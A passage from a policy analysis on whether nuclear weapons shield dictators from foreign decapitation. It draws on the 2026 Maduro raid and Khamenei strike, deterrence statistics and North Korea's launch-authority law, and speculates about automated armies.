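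### How the attackers found them, and what AI did

American intelligence couldn't find Saddam in 2003 even while the US army was overrunning Iraq, but in 2026 it found two rulers in their own capitals. The months of preparation are well documented, but AI's role is not.

A CIA team worked inside Venezuela from August 2025. Stealth drones and a human source who could get close to Maduro added to the team's intelligence, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). Caine said the Americans learned where Maduro lived, what he ate and what pets he kept. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, later credited the agency's hackers with a "flawless intelligence picture", according to Defense One's *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (2026). He didn't say which systems they had broken into or mention AI in the remarks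 Defense One reported.

The claim that the military used AI in the raid rests on anonymous sources. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the operation, who said the military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same, adding that the military had used Claude through the data company Palantir, but Reuters couldn't verify the story. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* notes that it isn't clear what the model did. It may only have summarised documents.

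The role of AI is clearer in the reporting on Khamenei, which again relies on unnamed sources. Williams, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Israel had hacked Tehran's road cameras years earlier, including those around Khamenei's compound, and used them to learn his guards' routines. Rosen (2026), summarising the same newspaper's account, writes that Israel also used AI systems to map his movements. On the day of the attack, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that he was due to meet senior officials as planned, and a human source for the CIA confirmed it, according to The News' *WSJ report sheds light on operation against Khamenei*. Khamenei also made himself easier to target by being at a known address in daylight, whereas he had reportedly sheltered in a bunker during a war with Israel in June 2025.

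AI's role in the wider bombing campaign is better established, because Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, confirmed it. He said that AI tools sifted data in seconds instead of hours or days, and that humans made the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. He named no system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies one as Maven, a Palantir product that combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications to locate enemy positions. It says the thousand targets of the first day were ten times what was possible before Maven. The tenfold increase is hard to check, and planners had months to choose targets in advance. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and critics blamed excessive reliance on AI for strikes that hit civilians,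 according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

As far as is publicly known, AI helped process what spies and hackers had gathered but didn't find either ruler on its own. A ruler with automated force would have fewer guards, cooks and aides for a foreign intelligence service to recruit, but he would depend on many more cameras, robots and networks that it could hack. Iran's attackers used the cameras it had installed to watch its own streets to help kill its leader.

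### When killing the ruler ends the regime

A regime is the people and institutions that govern with a ruler and may carry on without him. In Iraq and Libya, the attackers and their allies brought down the regime first and caught the ruler months later. In Venezuela and Iran, the attackers removed the ruler, but the regime stayed in power.

| Ruler | Nuclear programme when attacked | What happened to him | What happened to the regime |
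|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein | None since 1991 | Captured eight months after Baghdad fell, hanged in 2006 | Destroyed by invasion and occupation |
| Muammar Gaddafi | Given up in 2003 | Killed two months after Tripoli fell | Destroyed by rebels with NATO air support |
| Nicolás Maduro | None | Seized in a night raid | Continues under his deputy |
| Ali Khamenei | Enriched uranium, no weapon | Killed on the first day | Continues under his son, still at war |

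In *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime*, Yeganeh (2026) explains Iran's endurance with the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that modern war is too complicated to direct minute by minute from the top, so even very centralised governments leave many decisions to lower-level commanders. Stalin, for example, sent representatives of his supreme command to the front with authority to take charge, because orders from the rear came too late. Iran's power is spread across the Revolutionary Guards, the regular army, the security agencies and the ministries, and these can replace dead commanders. According to Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, Iran had also prepared for its leader's death by splitting the Guards into 31 autonomous units with standing orders to fight on.

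Even when killing a ruler disrupts the government, the attacker gets what he wants only if the successor gives in. Yeganeh writes that Rodríguez has put up only token resistance to American demands, while Iran's new leadership has refused the terms on offer. The Iranian uprising that Trump called for did not bring the government down either. American officials were nonetheless debating in November whether to kill more Iranian leaders, according to NBC News, as cited in Yeni Safak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war*. DePetris (2026) argues in *Targeting Iran’s leaders will create a more dangerous regime* that the United States has already tried this, killing dozens of commanders, ministers and defence officials in the first weeks of the war without ending it.

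A one-person regime would have little of what kept Iran's regime in power. It might have no body that could name a successor within a week and no officers with a stake in the regime's survival. If its machines obeyed only the ruler and stopped when he died, one missile could end the regime, which took an invasion in Iraq. Foreign governments would then have a stronger reason to try to kill him, and the country might fall to whoever first gained control of the machines.

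AI systems could replace the lower commanders in Pape's argument and keep fighting on orders the ruler gave before his death, much as the Guards' units did. Killing the ruler might then achieve less than killing Khamenei did. Mojtaba Khamenei can decide that the blockade is no longer worth it, whereas machines with fixed orders could not make that decision unless the ruler had allowed for it, and nobody would have the authority to surrender. An attacker who suspected such an arrangement would hesitate even if the ruler had no nuclear weapons. The comparison with Iran is limited because the Guards' units consist of people who can judge when to stop, and nobody has yet run an army without people.

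### The period of danger

A ruler who tries to build a bomb is most vulnerable before he finishes it. Foreign governments learn that he may soon have one, which gives them a new reason to attack. He can't yet retaliate with it, so p, the chance of nuclear retaliation in the inequality p × L > G, is zero. Any gain greater than the expected losses from a conventional war is then enough to justify an attack. Foreign governments also have a reason to attack soon, because once he has usable weapons he might destroy one of their cities in response.

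Iran deliberately stayed in this period for decades. Narang and Vaddi (2025), in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, call it the "quintessential nuclear hedger", a state that acquires the means to build a bomb but stops short of building it. Israel and the United States responded with sabotage and assassinations but did not openly bomb its nuclear sites. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

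By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the agency's benchmark of 25 kilograms each. But to have a weapon it could fire, Iran would still have had to enrich the uranium further, turn it into metal, build a working device and fit that to a missile. That month Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and eight months later they killed Khamenei. The prospect of an Iranian bomb was enough to worry the United States and its allies but not enough to deter an attack, as NK Insider's *When the U.S. steps in, North Korea listens and learns* argues.

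Narang and Vaddi think other governments will conclude that they should build a bomb quickly and not trust diplomacy. But speed might not have saved Iran. If spies had discovered a rush to build a weapon, Israel would probably have attacked earlier, while Iran still had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. The outcome also depends on what else protects the ruler while the bomb is being built. For years Iran could threaten Israel with the rockets of its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. Israel attacked the nuclear sites only after badly weakening Hezbollah and damaging Iran's air defences in 2024. North Korea, by contrast, could still threaten Seoul with artillery when it tested its first bomb.

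Iran is still in the vulnerable period before a country has a bomb. Its security chief has repeated that it won't send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Trump's options in November included attacking an enrichment site at Pickaxe Mountain. A dictator in a small country who automated his army before he had a bomb would face the same period of vulnerability, but someone who seized power in a country that already had nuclear weapons would avoid it.

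### Does the missing bomb explain the attacks?

In *Israel's air campaign against Iran is exactly why N Korea built nukes*, Kelly (2025) bases the case for the bomb on three events. Trump threatened North Korea in 2017 but didn't attack, Russia used nuclear threats to limit Western help for Ukraine, and Israel bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. The raid on Venezuela and the killing of Khamenei came later and seem to strengthen his argument.

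A list of rulers who fell to foreign attack leaves out the dictators whom nobody attacked. Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979 and Isaias Afwerki has ruled Eritrea since 1993. Neither has nuclear weapons, and no foreign power had invaded to remove either by the end of 2025. Robert Mugabe held power in Zimbabwe for 37 years until his own army removed him. Most dictators without the bomb never face a foreign attempt to overthrow them, usually because no strong state wants to try.

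A fairer test picks the countries before the outcome is known. In 2002 President George W. Bush named Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil", and one of his officials soon added Libya, Syria and Cuba. Foreign attacks have since helped to remove or kill the rulers of three of the five that never built a bomb. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 without trying to overthrow its president, and it had not attacked Cuba by the end of 2025. North Korea, the only one that built a bomb, escaped. That fits the theory that nuclear weapons protect a ruler, but if North Korea had faced the same three-in-five risk as the others, it would still have had a two-in-five chance of escaping. Venezuela wasn't on the list. Statistical studies can compare far more states.

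The attackers' motives also varied from case to case. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that many American officials and analysts saw no imminent threat from Iran, and that the United States joined the war partly because of pressure from Israel's prime minister. Toda Peace Institute's *Why North Korea Won't Be Trump's Next Target* points out that no comparable ally urges Washington to attack North Korea. South Korea has long insisted that any preventive war on the North needs its consent, according to an article in 19FortyFive.

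The cases also aren't independent. The same article counts 2003 as one of three occasions when the United States came close to striking North Korea, and says the war in Iraq then tied Bush down. The invasion of another country without the bomb may therefore have helped protect North Korea three years before its first nuclear test. Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran, Caracas, why not Pyongyang* points out that Trump used force far more sparingly in his first term, when he faced Kim, than in his second. The article still counts North Korea's ability to hit American targets with nuclear weapons among the differences between the cases, and suggests that Kim's gamble paid off.

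The best evidence from these four cases that nuclear weapons protect a ruler is how much non-nuclear retaliation an American president was willing to accept. Trump said in November that he had expected the war with Iran to push the price of oil to $300 a barrel. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and Vance blamed the war for his party's loss of the Senate. Trump said that he would do it again. The expected economic shock didn't stop him, but the prospect of losing an American city might have.

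## Nuclear-armed states that were attacked, sanctioned or collapsed

Nuclear weapons haven't always kept foreign troops out of the states that own them, though they might have kept American forces out of Caracas and Tehran. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, Pakistani soldiers seized mountain posts in Indian Kashmir in 1999, and Ukraine invaded part of Russia in 2024. None of the four attacked states used its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke up while it still had some 30,000 warheads, and South Africa's white government dismantled its bombs a few years before it gave up power.

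### Israel in 1973

Israel has never said publicly that it has nuclear weapons, but *Tempting Fate*, Avey's study of why states without the bomb challenge states that have it, shows that Egyptian leaders knew. Avey estimates that Israel had about 15 warheads in 1973, each roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Egypt was unusually vulnerable because most of its people live along the Nile. American diplomats had warned in 1964 that a single well-placed bomb could send a 400-foot wall of water down the valley. In the inequality p × L > G, Egypt's possible loss, L, was close to the whole country.

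Egypt attacked anyway because its leaders thought Israel was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons. Egypt wanted to regain the Sinai Peninsula and Syria wanted the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967 and which lay outside its older borders. Diplomacy had stalled, and President Anwar Sadat wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank, and force the United States to press Israel to withdraw. An Egyptian military official later recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders", which he said Egypt neither planned nor was able to do. Sadat also told Washington during the war that his aims were limited, and both Arab governments expected the Americans and the Soviets to restrain Israel.

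The war didn't stay entirely within those limits. With the Syrian army close to collapse, Sadat ordered his troops deeper into the Sinai against his generals' advice. The Israelis beat them back and crossed the canal themselves. An official American memorandum written at the height of the fighting said Israel would probably use an atomic bomb before it gave up its 1967 borders.

Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, considered a nuclear threat or demonstration, but Prime Minister Golda Meir and other leaders ruled out nuclear strikes. At most, Avey writes, Israel checked its missiles in a way that Washington would notice, probably to speed up deliveries of conventional arms. In a one-person regime, nobody could overrule a frightened ruler. Foreign governments would have to guess how that ruler would react, which makes a limited attack on him riskier than the attack on Israel was.

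### The Falklands and Kargil

The Falklands are a British territory in the South Atlantic that had about 1,800 inhabitants in 1982. Argentina's military government, which claimed the islands and needed a success at home, invaded that year, expecting Britain to protest and then negotiate. Britain demanded that the Argentines leave. When they stayed, it sent a fleet and retook the islands in ten weeks.

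British submarines could have destroyed Buenos Aires, but Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands never endangered the government in London, and British troops could retake them. Britain would also have lost the American support it was relying on if it had launched a nuclear attack over a few sheep-farming islands. The Argentine generals knew this, so the British arsenal hardly affected their decision to invade.

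India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought at Kargil, having tested them within weeks of each other in May 1998. The following winter Pakistani soldiers, whom their government described as local militants, crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights above the road that supplied Indian troops farther north. Pakistan wanted to cut the road and draw other governments into the Kashmir dispute. India sent infantry, artillery and aircraft to retake the peaks, and lost more than 500 soldiers doing so.

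India didn't need nuclear weapons to retake a few ridges from Pakistan, and using them would have exposed its own cities to retaliation. It also ordered its pilots not to cross the line into Pakistani-held territory. Pakistan's nuclear weapons probably contributed to that restraint, though India also wanted foreign support, which it got. In July 1999 President Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw. Pakistan's nuclear weapons didn't protect Sharif from his own army, which overthrew him three months later.

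### Ukraine's attacks on Russia

Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again with its full invasion in 2022. It tried to deter Western governments with implicit nuclear threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*. The fear of nuclear war was greatest in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces faced a devastating loss around the city of Kherson. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, compares it with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Russia had just declared Kherson part of its territory, yet it withdrew from the city in November.

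In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and within weeks held about a thousand square kilometres. Ukraine wanted to draw Russian troops away from its eastern front and to hold land it could trade in negotiations, not to advance on Moscow. Russia took most of the area back by the following spring, with North Korean help.

Ukraine's attack in June 2025 came closer to Russia's nuclear forces. Ukrainian agents hid small drones in cargo trucks near air bases and launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that by Ukraine's count the drones destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, some of them used for nuclear command and control. Russian doctrine had long held that a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear reply. The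 article considers it most significant that the attack could happen at all.

But the raid left Russia's missile submarines and mobile launchers untouched, so Russia could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Ukraine also had a military reason to hit the bombers, because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities. Russian leaders haven't explained their restraint. A nuclear strike would have done little to recover Kursk or make up for the lost aircraft, and it would have risked an American military response and the loss of trade with China and India.

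Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the usual fear of starting a war couldn't hold it back. A ruler who attacks his neighbours would create enemies in the same position. Losing ten bombers embarrassed Russia, but a similar raid could destroy most of the arsenal of a ruler who keeps a few dozen warheads at a handful of bases.

Western governments were more cautious than Ukraine. President Biden ruled out sending American troops, saying it would mean a third world war, and for long periods he withheld longer-range missiles. Russia's nuclear arsenal therefore probably helped keep the strongest potential attackers out, but Ukraine, a weaker country that Russia had invaded, still fought on Russian soil.

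Avey's theory accounts for much of this. He argues that a state without nuclear weapons can fight one that has them by keeping the danger to its opponent low, so that using nuclear weapons would do the opponent more harm than good. A weak challenger can do this more easily than a strong one because it poses less of a threat. He predicts that nuclear-armed states won't face major threats to their territory, vital military assets or governments in such wars. Ukraine's war with Russia has cast some doubt on the prediction about territory and military assets, but not on the one about governments.

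Avey counts sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between non-nuclear states. Nuclear states started some of the sixteen, such as China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, so the similar totals don't show that nuclear weapons fail to deter. Avey studies challengers without nuclear weapons, but the states most able to remove a dictator usually have them.

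### The Soviet Union in 1991

No foreign army attacked the Soviet Union in its last years. Its president, Mikhail Gorbachev, lost control of the nuclear weapons to his own ministers for three days, and the country broke up four months later.

Soviet officers carried three briefcases for authorising a nuclear launch, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials who opposed President Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link that his briefcase needed. For three days he couldn't have ordered a launch. The other two briefcases were with the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, who went along with the coup.

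It is unclear whether the plotters could have used the nuclear weapons. According to later accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to ignore any launch order from them. The Soviet Union had built a system for retaliating if an enemy killed its leaders, but it offered no protection against a coup by the leader's own colleagues.

The coup failed because soldiers and security officers wouldn't carry it through. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, gathered a crowd at his parliament building in Moscow, and an elite KGB unit declined to storm it. Two years earlier, the regime in nuclear-armed China had survived protests in Beijing, where enough soldiers obeyed orders. The general commanding one army refused to lead it against the protesters, so his superiors replaced him, and his army advanced into the city from the west and did much of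 the killing. Hundreds of people died, perhaps many more.

Automated force is supposed to remove this uncertainty, but the machines would obey whoever took control of them. With an automated army, the Moscow plotters might have succeeded on the first day, because no unit would have refused to storm the building. What happened to Gorbachev's briefcase also shows that a ruler can lose control of a weapon when someone else runs the communications.

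The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its economy was shrinking, the price of its oil exports had fallen sharply in 1986, and it was borrowing abroad to buy grain. The republics had been claiming power from Moscow since 1988. On 1 December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union dissolved. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December and passed control of the nuclear weapons to the Russian president, Yeltsin. The arsenal did not help Gorbachev hold the union together, because he could not credibly threaten to bomb Kyiv to keep Ukraine in it.

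Automated force might have let a harsher leader hold the Soviet republics, but it wouldn't have paid for imported grain. A ruler with few human workers and soldiers to feed could tolerate a poor population more easily than Gorbachev could. His machines and missiles would still cost money, though, and Russia struggled to maintain its nuclear forces when money ran short in the 1990s. Patrols by its missile submarines fell from about 60 in 1990 to none in 2002. In 1995 a regional power company cut off electricity to a submarine base over unpaid bills, and the navy sent armed men to restore it.

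Russia could withstand that decline because it had thousands of warheads and, for a while, no enemy that wanted to attack. With a small arsenal, a few broken launchers or one idle submarine could make the threat no longer credible. The warheads also need upkeep. Many modern designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half in about twelve years, so someone has to keep producing it and refilling the warheads.

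### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs from the late 1970s, while its white minority government was fighting Soviet-backed and Cuban forces in Angola. If the war went badly, the government intended to reveal the bombs to Western governments, or test one, to frighten them into helping. It had no serious plan to drop the bombs.

Pressure on South Africa grew during the same years. The UN had imposed a compulsory arms embargo in 1977. In 1985 American banks refused to renew their loans, and the government had to suspend debt payments. The United States added broad trade sanctions in 1986. South Africa's nuclear weapons were secret, so they couldn't deter any of this. Announcing them wouldn't have helped much, because the country's aircraft couldn't reach New York and nobody would have believed a threat to start a nuclear war over a bank loan.

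F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989 and ordered its nuclear bombs dismantled. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk told parliament about the weapons only in 1993, after they were gone. He said that the danger had receded, with Cuban troops leaving Angola and the Cold War ending, and that the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Critics suspected that his government also didn't want a Black-led government to inherit them. White rule ended with the election of 1994.

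Sanctions contributed to that outcome, but historians disagree about how much, because strikes, unrest, the cost of the war and the loss of the Soviet threat also contributed. North Korea has kept its weapons under heavier sanctions. South Africa's rulers also depended on people, which automated force could change. They conscripted white men to police a much larger Black population, whose labour ran the mines and factories. A ruler with machines to do the policing and the labour would still need foreign loans and technology, as South Africa did.

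### What the statistical studies found

A few wars can be found to support almost any theory, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across hundreds of disputes. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) used a record of all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They corrected for two selection effects, which are hidden processes that determine which cases appear in the data, because nuclear-armed states may get into different kinds of crisis from other states. They found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence. Having nuclear weapons made little difference to how often a state faced crises, but states still trying to build a bomb faced more of them. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit this last finding.

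Later research disputed how strong the protection is. According to an earlier estimate, two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) traced that figure to a computational error. When they compared pairs of states using better methods, they found no significant difference in the likelihood of war. Few pairs of states have both had the bomb, and Kargil is the clearest war between any of them. With so few cases, researchers cannot determine whether the bomb makes war ten times or ten million times less likely.

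Bell and Miller also found that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons see more low-level conflict but not more war. They think this is because states widen their ambitions after getting the bomb, not because the bomb lets them attack stronger neighbours. In a 2013 article for LSE, they urged researchers on nuclear weapons to meet high standards of transparency, because policymakers often lack the training to check statistical work.

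*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and criticised two of their choices. They had included every possible pair of states, even those with no likely reason to fight, and they had pooled all the pairs as if they were alike, although the United States and Bolivia, for example, differ in far more than their nuclear weapons. With methods that allow for such differences, it became much less certain that nuclear states are more aggressive, but they were still less likely to become targets in military disputes. That supports the idea of a nuclear shield, although the disputes in such data range from wars to seized fishing boats, and few of them threaten a ruler's survival.

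Nuclear weapons may also make conflict more indirect. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. A nuclear-armed dictator should therefore expect his rivals to support his enemies.

The other large body of work concerns whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it demands. In *Standoffs* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour or give something up. Counting each pair of states separately gives 242 cases, and in 49 of them the state making the threat had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann treated a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the use of force. The table gives the success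 rates. The adjusted figures account for conventional strength, past conflict, what was at stake and shows of force.

| Threats that succeeded | Made by nuclear-armed states | Made by other states |
|---|---|---|
| All threats, simple count | 20% | 32% |
| All threats, adjusted | 29% | 41% |
| Threats against non-nuclear states, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted gap of twelve points in the second row is not statistically significant, so the data don't prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they give no sign that the weapons help. Nuclear-armed states were about as likely as others to back a demand with a show of force (78% against 74%). Failed threats by nuclear-armed states include Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falklands and six South African threats against neighbours that supported the African National Congress. South Africa's bombs were still secret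 then, so its threats are a poor test of what a nuclear threat can do, but leaving them out raises the nuclear success rate by only two or three points.

*Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009), by contrast, found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones and that their crises were shorter. Matthew Kroenig, who also finds that nuclear superiority helps, objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Sechser's collection of threats was new and untested, while the older crisis data had stood up to years of use. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in the older data contain no coercive threat. In one of them, the Congo hostage crisis of 1964, the data record an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither made a demand of the other. This is a serious fault when the older data are used to judge whether threats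 work.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), think both camps have neglected selection. A government that expects a confrontation will usually stay out unless it is ready for the other side's nuclear weapons, so the confrontations that happen are evenly matched and their outcomes are hard to predict. A large nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat takes the target by surprise.

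A ruler who demands that foreign governments lift sanctions is making the kind of threat Sechser and Fuhrmann studied, and those governments could anticipate it. His nuclear weapons are unlikely to make them give in. Refusing to leave office is easier because it doesn't require anyone else to change course.

### A base-rate check

No foreign power has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. How strongly this suggests that the weapons protect governments depends on how many overthrows we would expect if they made no difference. By the end of 2025, the United States had possessed nuclear weapons for 80 years, the Soviet Union and then Russia for 76, Britain for 73, France for 65, China for 61 and Israel for 58. India and Pakistan had each possessed them for 27 years, counting from their 1998 tests, and North Korea for 19. South Africa had them for about 11 years. The total is 497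 state-years, counting one for each year that each state had the weapons.

Alexander Downes, co-author of the 2026 article on threats, has also compiled a list of governments overthrown from outside. It contains 120 successful cases between 1816 and 2008, according to *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, a review of his book by the anti-war group World BEYOND War. Standard lists of sovereign states contain roughly 14,400 state-years for that period, so the rate is about 0.83% per state per year. At that rate, about four overthrows would be expected in 497 state-years. If overthrows happen independently, the probability of none is about 2%.

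This is weaker evidence for the bomb than it looks, because nuclear states differ from the usual targets of imposed regime change. Weak or poor states are the most vulnerable, according to a Belfer Center summary of research. Honduras, Afghanistan, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic account for 24 of Downes's 120 cases. The five great powers, which few states could have overthrown anyway, account for 355 of the 497 nuclear state-years. The long-run rate may also be too high for the period since 1945, so the table includes an assumed rate half as large.

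| States counted | Yearly rate | Overthrows expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.83% | 4.1 | 2% |
| All ten | 0.42% | 2.1 | 13% |
| Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, North Korea | 0.83% | 1.2 | 31% |
| Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, North Korea | 0.42% | 0.6 | 55% |

Leaving out the great powers may be an overcorrection. Germany overran France in 1940, and the Allies overthrew the German government in 1945, so great powers did lose their governments to invaders before they had nuclear weapons. The great powers have not fought a total war against each other since, and nuclear weapons may be one reason.

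The remaining five states total 142 state-years without an overthrow, but the risk could still be substantial. If it were 2.1% a year, more than twice the historical average for all states, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no overthrow in 142 years. A ruler who faced that risk for thirty years would have a 47% chance of being overthrown from outside. The true risk is probably much lower, since a state with nuclear weapons is unlikely to be in more danger than an average one, but the count can't establish that. The years also aren't fully independent. Israel's 58 all come from one country with one powerful ally, and North Korea's 19 all come from one family's rule in a country that borders China.

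Leaders of nuclear-armed states have lost power to people inside their own countries more often than to foreign attack. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964, and Pakistan's army arrested Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 1999. Mikhail Gorbachev lost his office in 1991 after the leaders of Soviet republics dissolved the Soviet Union. Automated force would protect a ruler from much of that danger if it stayed under the ruler's control, so foreign attack would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

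## North Korea's rules for launching if Kim Jong Un is killed

Kim Jong Un's nuclear weapons protect him from a decapitation strike only if someone would launch them after his death. A North Korean law of September 2022 orders an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the system that controls the weapons. The constitution, revised in March 2026, allows Kim to delegate the authority to launch them. Neither the law nor the constitution names the people who would act after his death, so outsiders have to infer who they are from what they know about his army.

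### The always/never dilemma

The American political scientist Peter Feaver described the central problem of nuclear command as the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the right person orders a launch, and they must never go off otherwise. Most precautions serve one aim at the expense of the other. For example, storing warheads away from missiles stops a rebellious officer from firing them, but it also prevents an authorized launch in the first hour of a war.

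Cheon (2019), in *DPRK’S NC3 SYSTEM*, uses Feaver's distinction between assertive control, in which only the highest political leader has the authority to launch, and delegative control, in which others may launch in certain conditions. Assertive control guards against coups and accidents, but an enemy might disable the whole arsenal by killing the leader. Delegation removes that reason to kill him but gives more people the ability to launch.

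How much freedom a state gives its officers to use nuclear weapons depends partly on its military plans. Vipin Narang compared Pakistan and India in his 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early against India's larger army, so it has to give its officers more freedom than India, which plans to use its weapons in retaliation.

Pakistan's army already controls the country's nuclear weapons, so it gives up little power by trusting its own officers to launch them. But in a one-person regime, an officer who can launch without the ruler is a possible rival. Kim has replaced most of the officials and commanders his father appointed, and Cheon concludes that he doesn't fully trust the new ones either.

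A dictator may still delegate launch authority if he fears foreigners more than his officers. Saddam Hussein distrusted his generals, but Iraq told UN inspectors in 1995 that during the Gulf War it had authorized commanders in advance to fire chemical and biological warheads if an enemy hit Baghdad with nuclear weapons.

*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, published by 38 North, a North Korea research site at the Stimson Center in Washington, sets out five arrangements Kim could choose.

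| Arrangement | Who could launch after Kim's death | Main cost to Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared order | Commanders carrying out a plan he fixed in advance | No flexibility, and killing him early may still work |
| Named successor | The next in line, at a separate command centre | He creates a possible rival |
| Freedom over details once Kim has decided to launch | Commanders, if he decided before he died | He may decide too late, or too early |
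| Authority given in advance | Commanders who lose contact with him | Mistaken launches, and an admission that others can decide |
| Split by type of weapon | Elite units with short-range missiles | The long-range missiles still depend on him |

The prepared order suits Kim best politically, because he makes the only decision and appoints no deputy. Its military weakness is that he has to hand the order over when he fears an attack, and a surprise attack would leave him no time to do so.

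A named successor solves that problem but would have his own reasons not to launch. A launch after Kim's death would bring American retaliation on the successor, while a ceasefire might leave him in charge of the country, so an attacker could count on him to hold back.

### What the 2022 law orders

North Korea's 2013 nuclear law reserved the final launch order for Kim but left open what would happen if he couldn't give it. The Supreme People's Assembly, a largely symbolic parliament, replaced the law on 8 September 2022. Under the new law, the nuclear forces obey Kim's "monolithic command", and he keeps "all decisive powers" over them. A new command organisation, whose members he appoints, helps him make and carry out decisions. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, writes in *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific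 Leadership Network, that he expects the organisation's role to be nominal.

CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the five conditions in which the law permits North Korea to use nuclear weapons:

1. An enemy has attacked with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
2. An enemy has attacked the leadership or the nuclear command organisation, with any kind of weapon, or is about to.
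3. An enemy has made a deadly attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
4. A war is under way, and North Korea needs nuclear weapons to stop it spreading or to seize the initiative.
5. Some other situation threatens the existence of the state or the safety of the people with catastrophe.

These conditions permit a strike and leave the decision to Kim. They are also very loose. Jun thinks they could cover a purely domestic political or economic crisis, in which Kim might use the weapons to stay in power.

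Article 3 of North Korea's nuclear law requires a launch if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system: "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately to destroy the hostile forces". The strike would follow a plan "decided in advance", according to *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022).

The condition for launching is danger to the command system, and that sentence doesn't mention Kim's death. A fatal heart attack wouldn't meet it. An air raid or cyberattack that cut him off from his missile bases might, even if he were unhurt. The sentence also doesn't specify who decides that the system is in danger.

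Kim had reasons to want such a rule well before an Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei in 2026. South Korea's Kill Chain plan provides for attacks on the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a nuclear attack looks imminent. Kim named the plan in his speech about the nuclear law, according to Smith's (2022) *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. Smith also cites a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, who found that in 2017 the Trump administration privately updated its own plans for a decapitation strike.

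### What the 2026 constitution adds

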